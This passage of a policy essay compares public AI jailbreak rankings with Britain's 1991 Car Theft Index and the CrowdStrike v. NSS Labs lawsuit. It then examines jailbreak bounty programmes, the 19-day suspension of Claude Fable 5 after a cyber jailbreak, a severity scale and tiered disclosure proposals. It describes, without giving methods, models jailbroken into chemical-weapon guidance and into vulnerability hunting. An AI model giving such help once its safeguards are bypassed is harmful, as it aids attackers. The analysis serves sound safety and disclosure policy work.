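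That evaluation also includes a result inconvenient for the US government. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, whereas in 2025 CAISI had found GPT-5 mini 35% cheaper than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI would have left out the newer comparison if it were simply producing propaganda.

Better testing can't remove the bias that comes from choosing which results to publish. President Trump's AI Action Plan, as NIST describes it, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. It also asks CAISI to assess American systems, but NIST mentions no matching instruction to publish the results. CAISI is the US government's main point of contact with the AI industry for testing, so it has relationships with American companies to protect. Even if every figure it publishes were accurate, the public record would favor American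 models, because they would appear mainly as the standard that Chinese models fall short of. To correct this, CAISI would have to publish safeguard results for all leading developers under the same rule, including Nvidia and other American makers of open-weight models.

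## Earlier public rankings: car theft and security software

In 1991 the British government published a list of the car models that thieves stole most often. In 2017 the testing firm NSS Labs ranked 13 security products, and a company near the bottom went to court to stop the ranking. The car list is mainly relevant to the weakest-model argument, because any car thief could read it. The court case is relevant to the other two objections, because the company complained that the ranking would misuse its trade secrets and mislead its customers.

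### How the Home Office built the Car Theft Index

Recorded car thefts reached 494,000 in 1990, 26% more than the year before, according to Hansard (1991), the official record of Parliament. In the 1980s, researchers for the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, had shown that carmakers could fit much better locks at little cost, but carmakers took little interest. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing observes that manufacturers have resisted changing products when a crime does not directly harm them. A carmaker loses nothing when a thief takes a car it has already sold. AI developers are in a similar position because misuse often harms people who are neither the developer nor its customers.

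In May 1990 a minister promised Parliament that the Home Office would rank cars by their vulnerability to theft and publish the ranking (Hansard, 1990). The Car Theft Index came out on 15 April 1991 (Hansard, 1991), and the Home Office researcher who built it described the method in *Car Theft in England and Wales* (Houghton, 1992).

For each model, the index divided the number of thefts in a year by the average number of cars on the road. Thieves stole more of the third version of the Ford Escort than of any other car, so a ranking by number of thefts would have made it look the worst. But there were 1.57 million on the road, and thieves took only about 3% of them a year. The previous version of the Escort had less than a third as many cars on the road and nearly as many thefts, so its theft rate was about three times as high.

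The police's national computer deleted a stolen car's record once officers recovered the car, so it held too many cars taken by professionals and too few abandoned by joyriders. Houghton's team instead collected the registration numbers of stolen vehicles from 16 of the 43 police forces. These covered nearly 109,000 thefts, including just over 70,000 of cars; the rest were of vans, motorcycles and other vehicles. The team left out thefts of goods from inside cars because victims reported only about 40% of them, and that share might have varied between models.

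Since the police figures were a sample, each theft rate had a margin of error, and many of the margins overlapped. Houghton concluded that a simple ranked list was impossible and sorted the models into bands:

| Risk of theft | Share that thieves took in a year | Average for the band | Number of the 50 commonest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | over 4% | 6% | 7 (six Fords and a Vauxhall) |
| Medium | 1–4% | just over 2% | 18 |
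| Low | under 1% | 0.7% | 25 |

The team placed the boundaries where few models were likely to cross them by chance. When it recalculated the index using only cars registered in the areas of the 16 forces, two models moved between high and medium risk, and about a dozen moved between medium and low. AI testers could use this method. The six AI models that were nearly level in Cisco's study, for instance, would share a band, so no company could advertise a half-point lead.

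A model's band reflected its locks, how much thieves wanted the car and where its owners parked it, and Houghton did not try to separate these causes. He thought most cars were so easy to break into that security would not determine their positions. When his team split the models further, every car in a new "very high risk" group, where thieves took at least 12% of the cars a year, was a high-performance version. Estate versions were much less likely to be stolen than other versions of the same car. A manufacturer could fairly have objected that a poor rating reflected its customers and engines as much as its security.

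### Did the index make cars more secure?

Ministers used the index to put pressure on the industry. Hansard (1991) records that the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, met the manufacturers' trade body and the insurers nine days after publication. An opposition MP complained that the government had dithered for five years when it could have imposed minimum security standards. Baker replied that he was pressing other European countries to agree a directive on car security. Manufacturers faced a public ranking and the prospect of regulation at the same time, and it is hard to say which had more effect.

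Vehicle theft rose until 1993 and then fell for about two decades. In *Reducing criminal opportunity*, Home Office researchers Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016) tentatively attribute between a quarter and a half of the fall to electronic immobilisers, which prevent an engine from starting without the right key. A 1995 European directive required them on all new passenger cars from October 1998.

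Neither the index nor immobilisers can explain much of why car theft began to fall. In 1993 fewer than 5% of vehicles had an electronic immobiliser, and in the first years of the decline thefts also fell sharply among cars with no security devices. Burglary rose and fell in a similar pattern, which a ranking of cars could hardly have caused.

Immobilisers had a clearer effect later. Morgan and colleagues compared recorded vehicle thefts in seven countries in the five years before and after immobilisers reached half of all vehicles:

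| Country | Year the law required immobilisers on new cars | Year half of vehicles had them | Change in thefts over the five years before | Change over the five years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1998 | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 1998 | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 1998 | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 1998 | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2001 | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
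| United States | none | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2007 | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

The United States and Australia already had public theft rankings when Britain published its own. An American insurance research body issued one every year, and an Australian motoring association published one for New South Wales. In the five years before half of vehicles had immobilisers, recorded thefts fell by only 2% in the United States and rose by 9% in Australia. These figures are only weak evidence that a ranking alone doesn't cut theft by much, because the American figure leaves out the 1990s and the Australian ranking covered only one state.

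Rankings may still have helped to get devices into cars. Manufacturers began fitting immobilisers before any law required them, and by 1994 most new medium-sized and expensive cars had them. Small cars, which made up just over 60% of the fleet, mostly went without until about 1997, a year before the legal deadline. Publicity and insurers may have been enough to persuade the makers of expensive cars, while the makers of cheaper cars waited for the law.

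Some of the improvement would have happened without the index. Farrell and Brown (2016), in *On the Origins of the Crime Drop*, found that effective security had reached some high-risk cars from the mid-1980s. Houghton's own data support this. He compared theft rates for newer and older versions of four popular models whose makers had improved the locks between 1986 and 1989, before the index existed. For three of the models, the rate fell by more than the cars' age could explain.

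The government also hoped that car owners would respond to the index, but Morgan and colleagues found little evidence that owners added immobilisers to cars they already had. The only large-scale case they could find was in Western Australia, where the state paid a substantial subsidy and eventually made the devices compulsory. If the index had an effect, it seems to have been through ministers and manufacturers. Similarly, a hospital that reads a table of jailbreak costs may change its own systems less than the table's publisher expects.

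The government did not keep up the pressure either. Houghton wanted a regular index but thought it impractical without a national database of thefts. Hansard's *Car crime* records a minister saying in 1995 that the Home Office did not routinely collect the make and year of stolen vehicles. Later editions of the index did appear, and by the time the 2002 figures came out, the trade body was quoting it in its own favour. Just Auto reports that the trade body's chief executive said the figures supported research showing that a new car was virtually impossible to steal without the correct keys. The comment left out the older cars that the same companies had sold.

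### Did it help thieves?

Nobody seems to have studied whether thieves read the car theft index. Thefts rose for two years after it was published, but they had already been rising quickly, so the increase is weak evidence that publishing it did harm.

Thieves had little need of the index, because it summarised what they had already been doing and they had no shortage of easy cars. In a 1992 study of car thieves in Greater Manchester, which Morgan and colleagues cite, a fifth said they could get into a car and drive it away in 30 seconds or less. Another 18% said it took up to a minute.

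Publicity can steer thieves towards a target, though. In 1987 the Beastie Boys, an American rap-rock group, wore Volkswagen badges in their videos, and teenagers in Britain and the United States began pulling badges off parked cars. Volkswagen dealers reportedly gave out hundreds of free replacements a day. The videos made people want badges that had always been easy to remove. This is close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, but a ranking of weak locks does not make anyone want a car more.

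A public ranking did not protect the cars that thieves already favoured. The second version of the Vauxhall Astra was in the high-risk band in 1991, and an Astra of that version, built between 1990 and 1992, topped the 2002 index's list of the ten most vulnerable cars (AM-online, 2002). Cars from before 1995 were three times as likely to be stolen as new ones, because manufacturers had improved their new models while the older cars stayed on the road with their original locks.

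As new cars became harder to steal, thieves turned to older ones, but total thefts still fell. Some of the most committed thieves began burgling houses for car keys or robbing drivers, which did more harm per theft. In Australia, however, the switch to older cars probably cancelled out the benefit of immobilisers for years, because so many unprotected cars remained.

Morgan and colleagues were more worried about theft methods than about lists of car models. By 2016 thieves could buy equipment that defeated immobilisers, but few seemed to be using it. The researchers offered four possible reasons: there were fewer would-be thieves, the equipment took money and planning, other security such as cameras deterred thieves, or word had not yet spread from experienced thieves to casual ones. They called the last the most worrying. FAR.AI made a similar distinction between names and methods.

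### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a ranking

NSS Labs tested security products and sold the results to people choosing what to buy. CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that detects and blocks attacks on a company's computers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware described their dispute in its ruling in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike thought the results were inaccurate, and NSS did more testing. While the companies were discussing a third round, apparently in January 2017, NSS told CrowdStrike that it also planned a public test.

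CrowdStrike refused to take part, and NSS got access to Falcon through Constellation, a CrowdStrike customer. CrowdStrike sued on 10 February, four days before NSS was due to present its results at a large security conference. CrowdStrike asked the court to stop NSS from using Falcon in any public test and from publishing anything about the company.

CrowdStrike relied on two contracts. Its agreement with NSS barred NSS from keeping confidential information from the private test in order to run a public one without written approval. CrowdStrike argued that this ruled out any public test, but the court was not convinced that NSS had used anything from the private one. CrowdStrike's standard customer terms also barred outsiders from using Falcon and prohibited "any competitive analysis". The court found no evidence that NSS knew of Constellation's contract. Any breach of that contract was Constellation's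 and had already happened, so an order could not prevent it.

CrowdStrike also claimed that NSS had misappropriated trade secrets, a legal version of the argument about proprietary defences. The court agreed that Falcon's detection methods were trade secrets, but it read the report before publication and found none of them there. NSS had tested Falcon as a "black box", recording how it stood up to different threats without revealing how it worked. FAR.AI tested AI models in much the same way. The ruling supports the view that an outsider's score reveals little about a defence's design.

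CrowdStrike's remaining complaint was that a wrong ranking would damage its reputation and sales. The court replied that the company could rebut the results publicly, and that buyers would learn from the exchange how far to trust NSS. It also considered how a delay would affect NSS, since security products change so fast that even a temporary ban could have made the report worthless. Finally, it pointed to the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard-form contract terms that forbid customers from assessing a product's performance.

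SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* reports that the court refused the order on 13 February and NSS published the next day. Falcon came 12th of 13 and received a "caution" rating. Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails* reports that Cylance, a rival that came third, issued a press release about its "recommended" rating. The full comparison cost $2,500, and the results for one company cost $750.

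The report's price weakens the court's reasoning about rebuttal. Anyone could read Cylance's press release, but a small business would have had to pay $2,500 for the comparison behind it, which it would also have needed to judge CrowdStrike's reply. The marketing argument applies well to this case, and the paywall probably made the problem worse.

The court allowed NSS to publish but did not decide whether the test was accurate, and it had only three days and lacked full evidence. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike called the work "bad tests, bad data and bad results". Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails in Bid to Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results* also reports his complaint that NSS made money by selling its reports and its own security platforms, and that security software had no equivalent of Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. NSS's chief executive,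 Vikram Phatak, disputed this description of his company. Kurtz had an obvious interest in discrediting the test, but his complaint about testers with something to sell applies equally to Cisco, F5 and Gray Swan.

An AI developer might be able to block a ranking without going to court. NSS could test Falcon because a customer already had it, but FAR.AI sent its attacks to models running on the developers' own computers, where a developer can close a tester's account. The same ruling would probably make it hard for a developer to suppress results that a tester already had, at least in Delaware, but it would not help a tester who had lost access.

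### Why AI models are a harder case

A car thief can only steal a car that is within reach. Suppose a share *s* of the cars in a town have immobilisers, and a thief looks at *k* cars before giving up. The chance that all of them have immobilisers, so that the thief goes home without one, is *s* multiplied by itself *k* times, or *s^k*:

| Share of cars with immobilisers | Thief looks at 1 car | Thief looks at 5 | Thief looks at 20 |
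|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a thief's persistence matters. When half of the cars had immobilisers, a thief willing to try five cars would nearly always have found an unprotected one. Thefts still fell by 34–46% over the next five years, partly because the share of protected cars kept growing and probably also because many casual thieves gave up early.

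Attackers who want help from an AI model can try every leading model in an afternoon. In FAR.AI's test, two of the four models resisted every attack, but an attacker who tried all four would still have found a weak one. Any number of people can also use the same weak model, whereas a stolen car is no longer available to the next thief. Better safeguards at three companies out of four would therefore prevent less misuse than the car figures suggest, unless attackers don't bother to try the fourth company's model or the other three catch them first.

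Developers can also fix weaknesses much faster than carmakers could. In the seven countries, half of all vehicles had immobilisers only eight to 14 years after the first ones appeared. A company that runs its model on its own computers can add a filter for every user within days. The danger from publishing a particular weakness may pass just as quickly, though safeguards that are weak overall take longer to rebuild. Open-weight models are more like the old Astras, because their developers can't recall them.

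Attackers may also learn more from an AI safeguard score than thieves did from the Car Theft Index. The index counted crimes that had already happened, so thieves as a group knew its contents before the Home Office did. A safeguard score comes from attacks that a tester ran, and it may reveal a weakness that no criminal has found. The lack of visible harm from the index is therefore only mild reassurance about publishing jailbreak costs. A closer parallel would be a later rating of new cars by Thatcham Research, which judged six of 11 models to have poor security.

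In other ways a count of crimes is better than a test score. A carmaker could not improve its ranking by preparing for a test, since only fewer thefts would lower its rate. But an equivalent count for AI would be very hard to make. Houghton could rely on owners to report 95% of car thefts, because they had to do so to claim on their insurance, and a car's registration number identified the exact model. Someone harmed by a hacker who had used a chatbot will rarely know which chatbot it was. The developers' own counts of misuse would be a poor substitute, because they depend on how hard each company looks for it.

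## Jailbreak reports kept private, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Researchers who find a jailbreak usually report it to the company that made the model, which then decides how serious it is and often whether anybody else hears about it. The Home Office could count car thefts because owners reported them to the police, but researchers have no similar body to tell about jailbreaks.

### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

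Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this arrangement is failing. They say that many developers offer no official way to report a jailbreak, and that existing programmes almost always make researchers sign non-disclosure agreements and leave the grading to the developer. Both have a stake in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers and could get more work under the reforms the two propose. Barton-Cooper writes partly from a frustrating experience with SpaceXAI. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages support most of what the two write about those companies.

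Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), researchers can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets the company's latest model to answer a set of harmful questions about biology. They must first sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may disclose the programme's existence and their membership of it, but they may not reveal "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic sets the payment with an "internal grading rubric" and reserves "sole criteria and discretion" over which jailbreaks count.

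OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the agreement, though the announcement doesn't give the agreement's terms. OpenAI was clearer than Anthropic about how to win the top reward. A single prompt had to get answers to all five biology questions, starting from a new chat and without setting off the moderation system. The complaint about hidden criteria therefore applies more to Anthropic, although OpenAI also decides alone which partial successes earn a smaller reward.

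Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' pages mention only biology. Somebody with a universal jailbreak for nerve agents would be eligible for neither programme, so the gap is wider than Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest.

They also write that a researcher outside the programmes has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak, which slightly overstates the problem. In May 2026 Anthropic excluded jailbreaks from its bounty for ordinary software flaws but gave an email address for reporting them. It promises people who report software flaws a reply within three business days and protection from legal action, but it is unclear whether either promise covers jailbreaks sent to that address. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems that also excludes jailbreaks, though it may reward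 a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

The only evidence on the other companies comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have. SpaceXAI provides an email address, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google relies on feedback buttons inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could complain about a particular answer but found no way to describe a jailbreak.

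### Confidentiality before and after the fix

Few people dispute that a working jailbreak can do harm until the developer fixes it, and that this is a reason to keep reports private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Anthropic has a further reason for privacy. It gives participants its test questions and free access to a model for practising attacks, and what they learn about the filters could help an attacker long after Anthropic had fixed any one jailbreak.

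Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that the companies' terms still apply after the problem is fixed, when most of the danger has passed. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or a set period had run out. They would also let researchers report the weakness to governments and to other developers whose models share it. It is legally unclear whether the present terms allow a participant to warn a second company.

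Anthropic already accepts something close to this for other kinds of flaw:

| Who found what | When the public may hear of it |
|---|---|
| A bounty participant finds a universal jailbreak for biology | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| An outsider finds a flaw in Anthropic's own software | Once Anthropic has confirmed the timing in writing |
| Anthropic finds a flaw in another organisation's software | After 30 days for serious flaws, 45 days for others, or after a patch |

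The last row comes from Anthropic's policy on flaws it finds itself, which allows exceptions for compelling security reasons. Anthropic sets other organisations a deadline that it does not accept for its own models.

There is a reasonable case for the difference, because a software patch usually closes the hole, whereas a new filter blocks most uses of one technique and may miss close variations on it. Google similarly says that fixing jailbreaks needs long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right, a 90-day wait before publication would often be too short.

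But that is a reason to withhold the method, not to let Anthropic and OpenAI hide how many universal jailbreaks researchers have reported or how long the fixes took. An attacker could do little with these figures, and a customer comparing the two companies would want them.

Strict terms may also push some researchers away from the programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe mostly critical comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's bounty, including one from a person who was interested but unwilling to sign. They add that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X, where attackers can use them at once. A few forum comments can't show how many researchers stay away, but each one who does is a loss to the developer and the public.

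### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had much stricter filters.

According to Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, adds from Anthropic's own report on the model that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak worked only on some requests.

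Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have stopped it from looking for, and their report reached the government. The law firm Mayer Brown, summarising press reports in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), writes that a US company had taken its concerns to senior officials. CNAS reports that several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

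At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became available.

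Neither side published the report. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. It said it had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to CNAS, the administration relied on a "highly credible trusted partner".

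The order was also legally unusual. Export controls normally cover goods, software and technical information. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had long advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called the use of the law unprecedented. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to Lutnick about what the order meant for the rest of the industry, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

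On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed suspended. Restoring the version with fewer safeguards first makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about how strong its filters were. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request.

The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms, taken from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Lutnick said on X that the government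 had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). In his public notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not say how large they were or how they had changed.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with the government to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. The filter bears on the dispute about how quickly developers can fix jailbreaks. Anthropic needed less than three weeks, but the 99% figure applies only to that technique, and the filter blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests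 than before.

### The severity scale and the open reporting channel

Much of the argument in June was about how severe the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure severity. In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has the same four components as the Frontier Model Forum's draft, which it calls capability gain (beyond the tools already available), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability. The four scores are added to give a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer can raise the result, for example when no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is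 to use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. A jailbreak with the same effect today would be CJS-0, since every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak, which led to the 19-day suspension, also provided no capability gain. In its tests, three less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. That would make the jailbreak a CJS-0.

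A different grader could reach a very different result. Anthropic didn't mention the exploit demonstration on 12 June but described it on 30 June, and it called the whole finding routine defensive work. Yet its own list of what Fable 5's filters should block includes writing exploits, as a high-risk activity. If a government grader gave the jailbreak one point for capability gain instead of zero, the other three scores would count. Ease of use and discoverability would probably score high, because the technique seems to have needed little skill, so the level could end up well above zero. The draft leaves room for the developer to set the capability score, which decides whether the others count.

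The scale also makes a jailbreak's severity depend on other companies' models. If a rival's model with weak safeguards counts as an available tool, then a jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives the same help is rated less severe. This is reasonable for judging one jailbreak, since an attacker gains nothing extra from it. But it also means the other models are held to the standard of the weakest widely available one.

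Anthropic also opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel doesn't cover biology or chemistry.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is much more open about hacking than about biology. Pressure probably explains the timing, but the terms were not new. By 7 May, a month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic already let people who found ordinary software flaws publish them after coordination and report similar flaws elsewhere. It may have treated cyber jailbreaks according to the customs of computer security, where researchers expect to publish. Biology has no such custom,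 and its worst outcomes are harder to undo.

### What comparable figures would have added

The decision to suspend Fable 5 depended on two comparisons. One was between what the jailbreak gave people and what they could already get from other models. The only published result comes from Anthropic, which named the models it had tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and no independent tester appears to have published a check. CNAS recommends a standing process that would have made this comparison directly. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government chose a response.

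The other comparison was whether Fable 5's safeguards were weaker than those of models that stayed on sale. Some evidence existed from April, when the UK AI Security Institute needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to help with hacking. The US government did not suspend GPT-5.5. FAR.AI's ranking placed Fable 5 among the two hardest models to jailbreak, but it came out four weeks after the model's return. Even a ranking published in May that included an earlier Claude model would have given officials no figure for Fable 5.

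Even a timely figure would not have settled the matter. Anthropic says that the model behind Fable 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, so a narrow gap in its safeguards could matter more than a universal jailbreak of a weaker model. Officials would have needed both the cost to jailbreak and a measure of what the model can do without safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues want developers to report together. The law also did not require officials to compare anything. Lutnick's letter cited two grounds, the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get the technology and a general power over emerging technologies essential to national security.

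The government also had more information than everybody else. It had helped test Fable 5 before launch, and Anthropic reports that CAISI has examined both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought so of the old ones, the suspension is harder to understand. However, CAISI has published named comparisons of Chinese models but does not appear to have published its results for Fable 5, so its opinion is known only from a sentence on Anthropic's website.

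Public figures would therefore have been most useful to people outside the negotiations. A member of Congress, a judge in the customer's lawsuit or a company that had built its products on Fable 5 had to choose between Anthropic's word and the government's. The accountability argument is usually about checking companies' claims, but here it also applies to the Commerce Department's claims.

### Whether developers now have a reason to publish less

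Amazon's report led to the suspension even though it was private, so publishing less would not have protected a developer. The secrecy hurt Anthropic, which had to defend itself against evidence that outsiders could not examine. It responded by publishing more than before, including a detailed list of what its filters should block, and admitted that the new filter had drawbacks.

A more cynical developer could conclude that the jailbreak did damage because the people who found it were free to tell the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave read the bounty agreements as barring participants from telling governments or other developers. If Amazon's researchers had been bound by such terms, Anthropic might have kept the finding private while it worked on a fix. The episode gives developers a reason to extend those agreements to more testers and to resist the exception for governments that Barton-Cooper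 and Gleave want. Partners may also become more careful about reporting, since Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and its own researchers' report led to the suspension of a product it sold.

One of the commitments Anthropic made to get Fable 5 back is to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, which means more disclosure, though not to the public. But the government can also reimpose the restrictions, and nobody has said what kind of jailbreak would lead it to do so. A company in that position has a reason to define "significant" narrowly and to keep borderline findings out of its reports.

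Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar motive unrelated to export controls. They quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting their models' risks, since "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Someone injured in an attack planned with a jailbroken model would find it easier to sue a company that had received a warning and done nothing. By this argument, a developer is legally safer if it never receives the report, or at least never writes an assessment of it.

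Their evidence that this happens is thin. They point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after public criticism. Anthropic had opposed the bill from the start. This shows that developers care about liability, but not that any of them ignored a jailbreak report because of it. SpaceXAI's silence could equally be due to a small safety team or a neglected inbox. Ignoring an emailed report is also a poor legal strategy, because the researcher keeps a copy and can prove when the company received it.

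The liability argument better explains why developers don't measure their own safeguards against rivals'. A company that runs such a test and comes last has created a record that a plaintiff would want. An outside tester doesn't face this risk. When FAR.AI publishes a cost to jailbreak, the record exists whether or not the developer wanted it, and the developer's safest course is then to fix the weakness.

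A public threshold for government action would weaken the other motive for secrecy. If developers knew the government would leave a CJS-1 jailbreak alone and might restrict a model after a CJS-4, they could report minor findings without fear of a suspension. The only precedent so far is a suspension over a jailbreak that the developer considers trivial.

That precedent may not apply widely. On 29 July FAR.AI reported hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have restricted either model. Officials may think those models are less dangerous than Fable 5, or may act only when a trusted company contacts them. So far, a bad score in a public ranking has had milder consequences for a developer than one private report to the government.

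## Proposals to tell regulators and evaluators more than the public

The Commerce Department suspended Claude Fable 5 because of a report that customers, legislators and most other developers never saw. Few people want working jailbreaks published, but outsiders could have judged the suspension better if they had known more. Several groups have proposed showing regulators or outside testers more of this information than the public sees. The proposals differ over who receives what, who decides what to hold back and whether anyone checks that decision.

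### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum published its reporting tiers for biology tests in March 2025, after discussions among experts. Its members would share a finding more widely only if they were highly confident that doing so would create neither an information hazard nor an attention hazard. The Forum worries that a report on dangerous biology may teach people how to misuse AI or draw their attention to the possibility.

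| Tier | Who may see it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Everybody | The research question, an outline of the method, the models tested, example tasks, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key suppliers | Detailed accounts of who might cause harm and how, full test methods, detailed interpretation of results, and techniques for getting the best performance out of a model |
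| 3. Private | The developer and others responsible for the model's safety, such as the tester or national security officials | Specific weaknesses, training data and private test questions |

The Forum doesn't say who should see a figure for the cost to jailbreak a model, and the answer seems to depend on the number. A high cost is a main finding and can be made public. A low cost points to an exploitable weakness, which the Forum would keep from the public until the developer had fixed it. The same result could go to the trusted network with the model's name and the method removed.

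This rule reveals some of what it is meant to hide, because readers will assume that any model with a missing score did badly. The tester could avoid this by not saying which models it had examined or by also leaving out some good scores, but either would make the published results less useful. A better approach would be to set a publication date before the test and release every model's score on that date.

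The Forum would allow wider disclosure of a specific weakness after it is fixed or after a set period, and gives 12 months as an example. That is much longer than the 30 to 90 days usual in computer security. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 seven months later. After a 12-month wait, customers would often learn about a weakness in a model they had already stopped using.

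Some of the experts wanted more openness from a developer that claims its model can't do something dangerous, because such a claim needs more checking and the evidence for it is less useful to attackers. By the same reasoning, a developer that advertises that nobody found a universal jailbreak should have to publish who looked for one, for how long and with what access.

The experts couldn't agree on whether to publish the techniques that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. The Forum suggests publishing how many hours the testers spent instead. This compromise would work well for a safeguard test, because expert hours are already one of the two common measures of how hard a model is to jailbreak.

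Whoever runs a test would decide which tier each result belongs in, and the Forum proposes no outside check on those decisions. A company could call an embarrassing finding a hazard and put it in the third tier without anyone outside knowing.

### What a score, a threshold and a classifier give away

The second tier includes other AI developers, so a company that followed the Forum's advice would tell its competitors things it kept from its customers. The objection that disclosure exposes proprietary defences is stronger against this proposal than against a public score, though how strong depends on what the company shares.

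Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access that a developer could give to outside evaluators:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal information | Send it messages, use a version trained without refusals, and switch the filters on and off | Which safeguards exist, how the filters and monitors fit together, and how well they perform |
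| 2. Substantial information | Also train it further on their own data and see how the filters respond to each message | The same |
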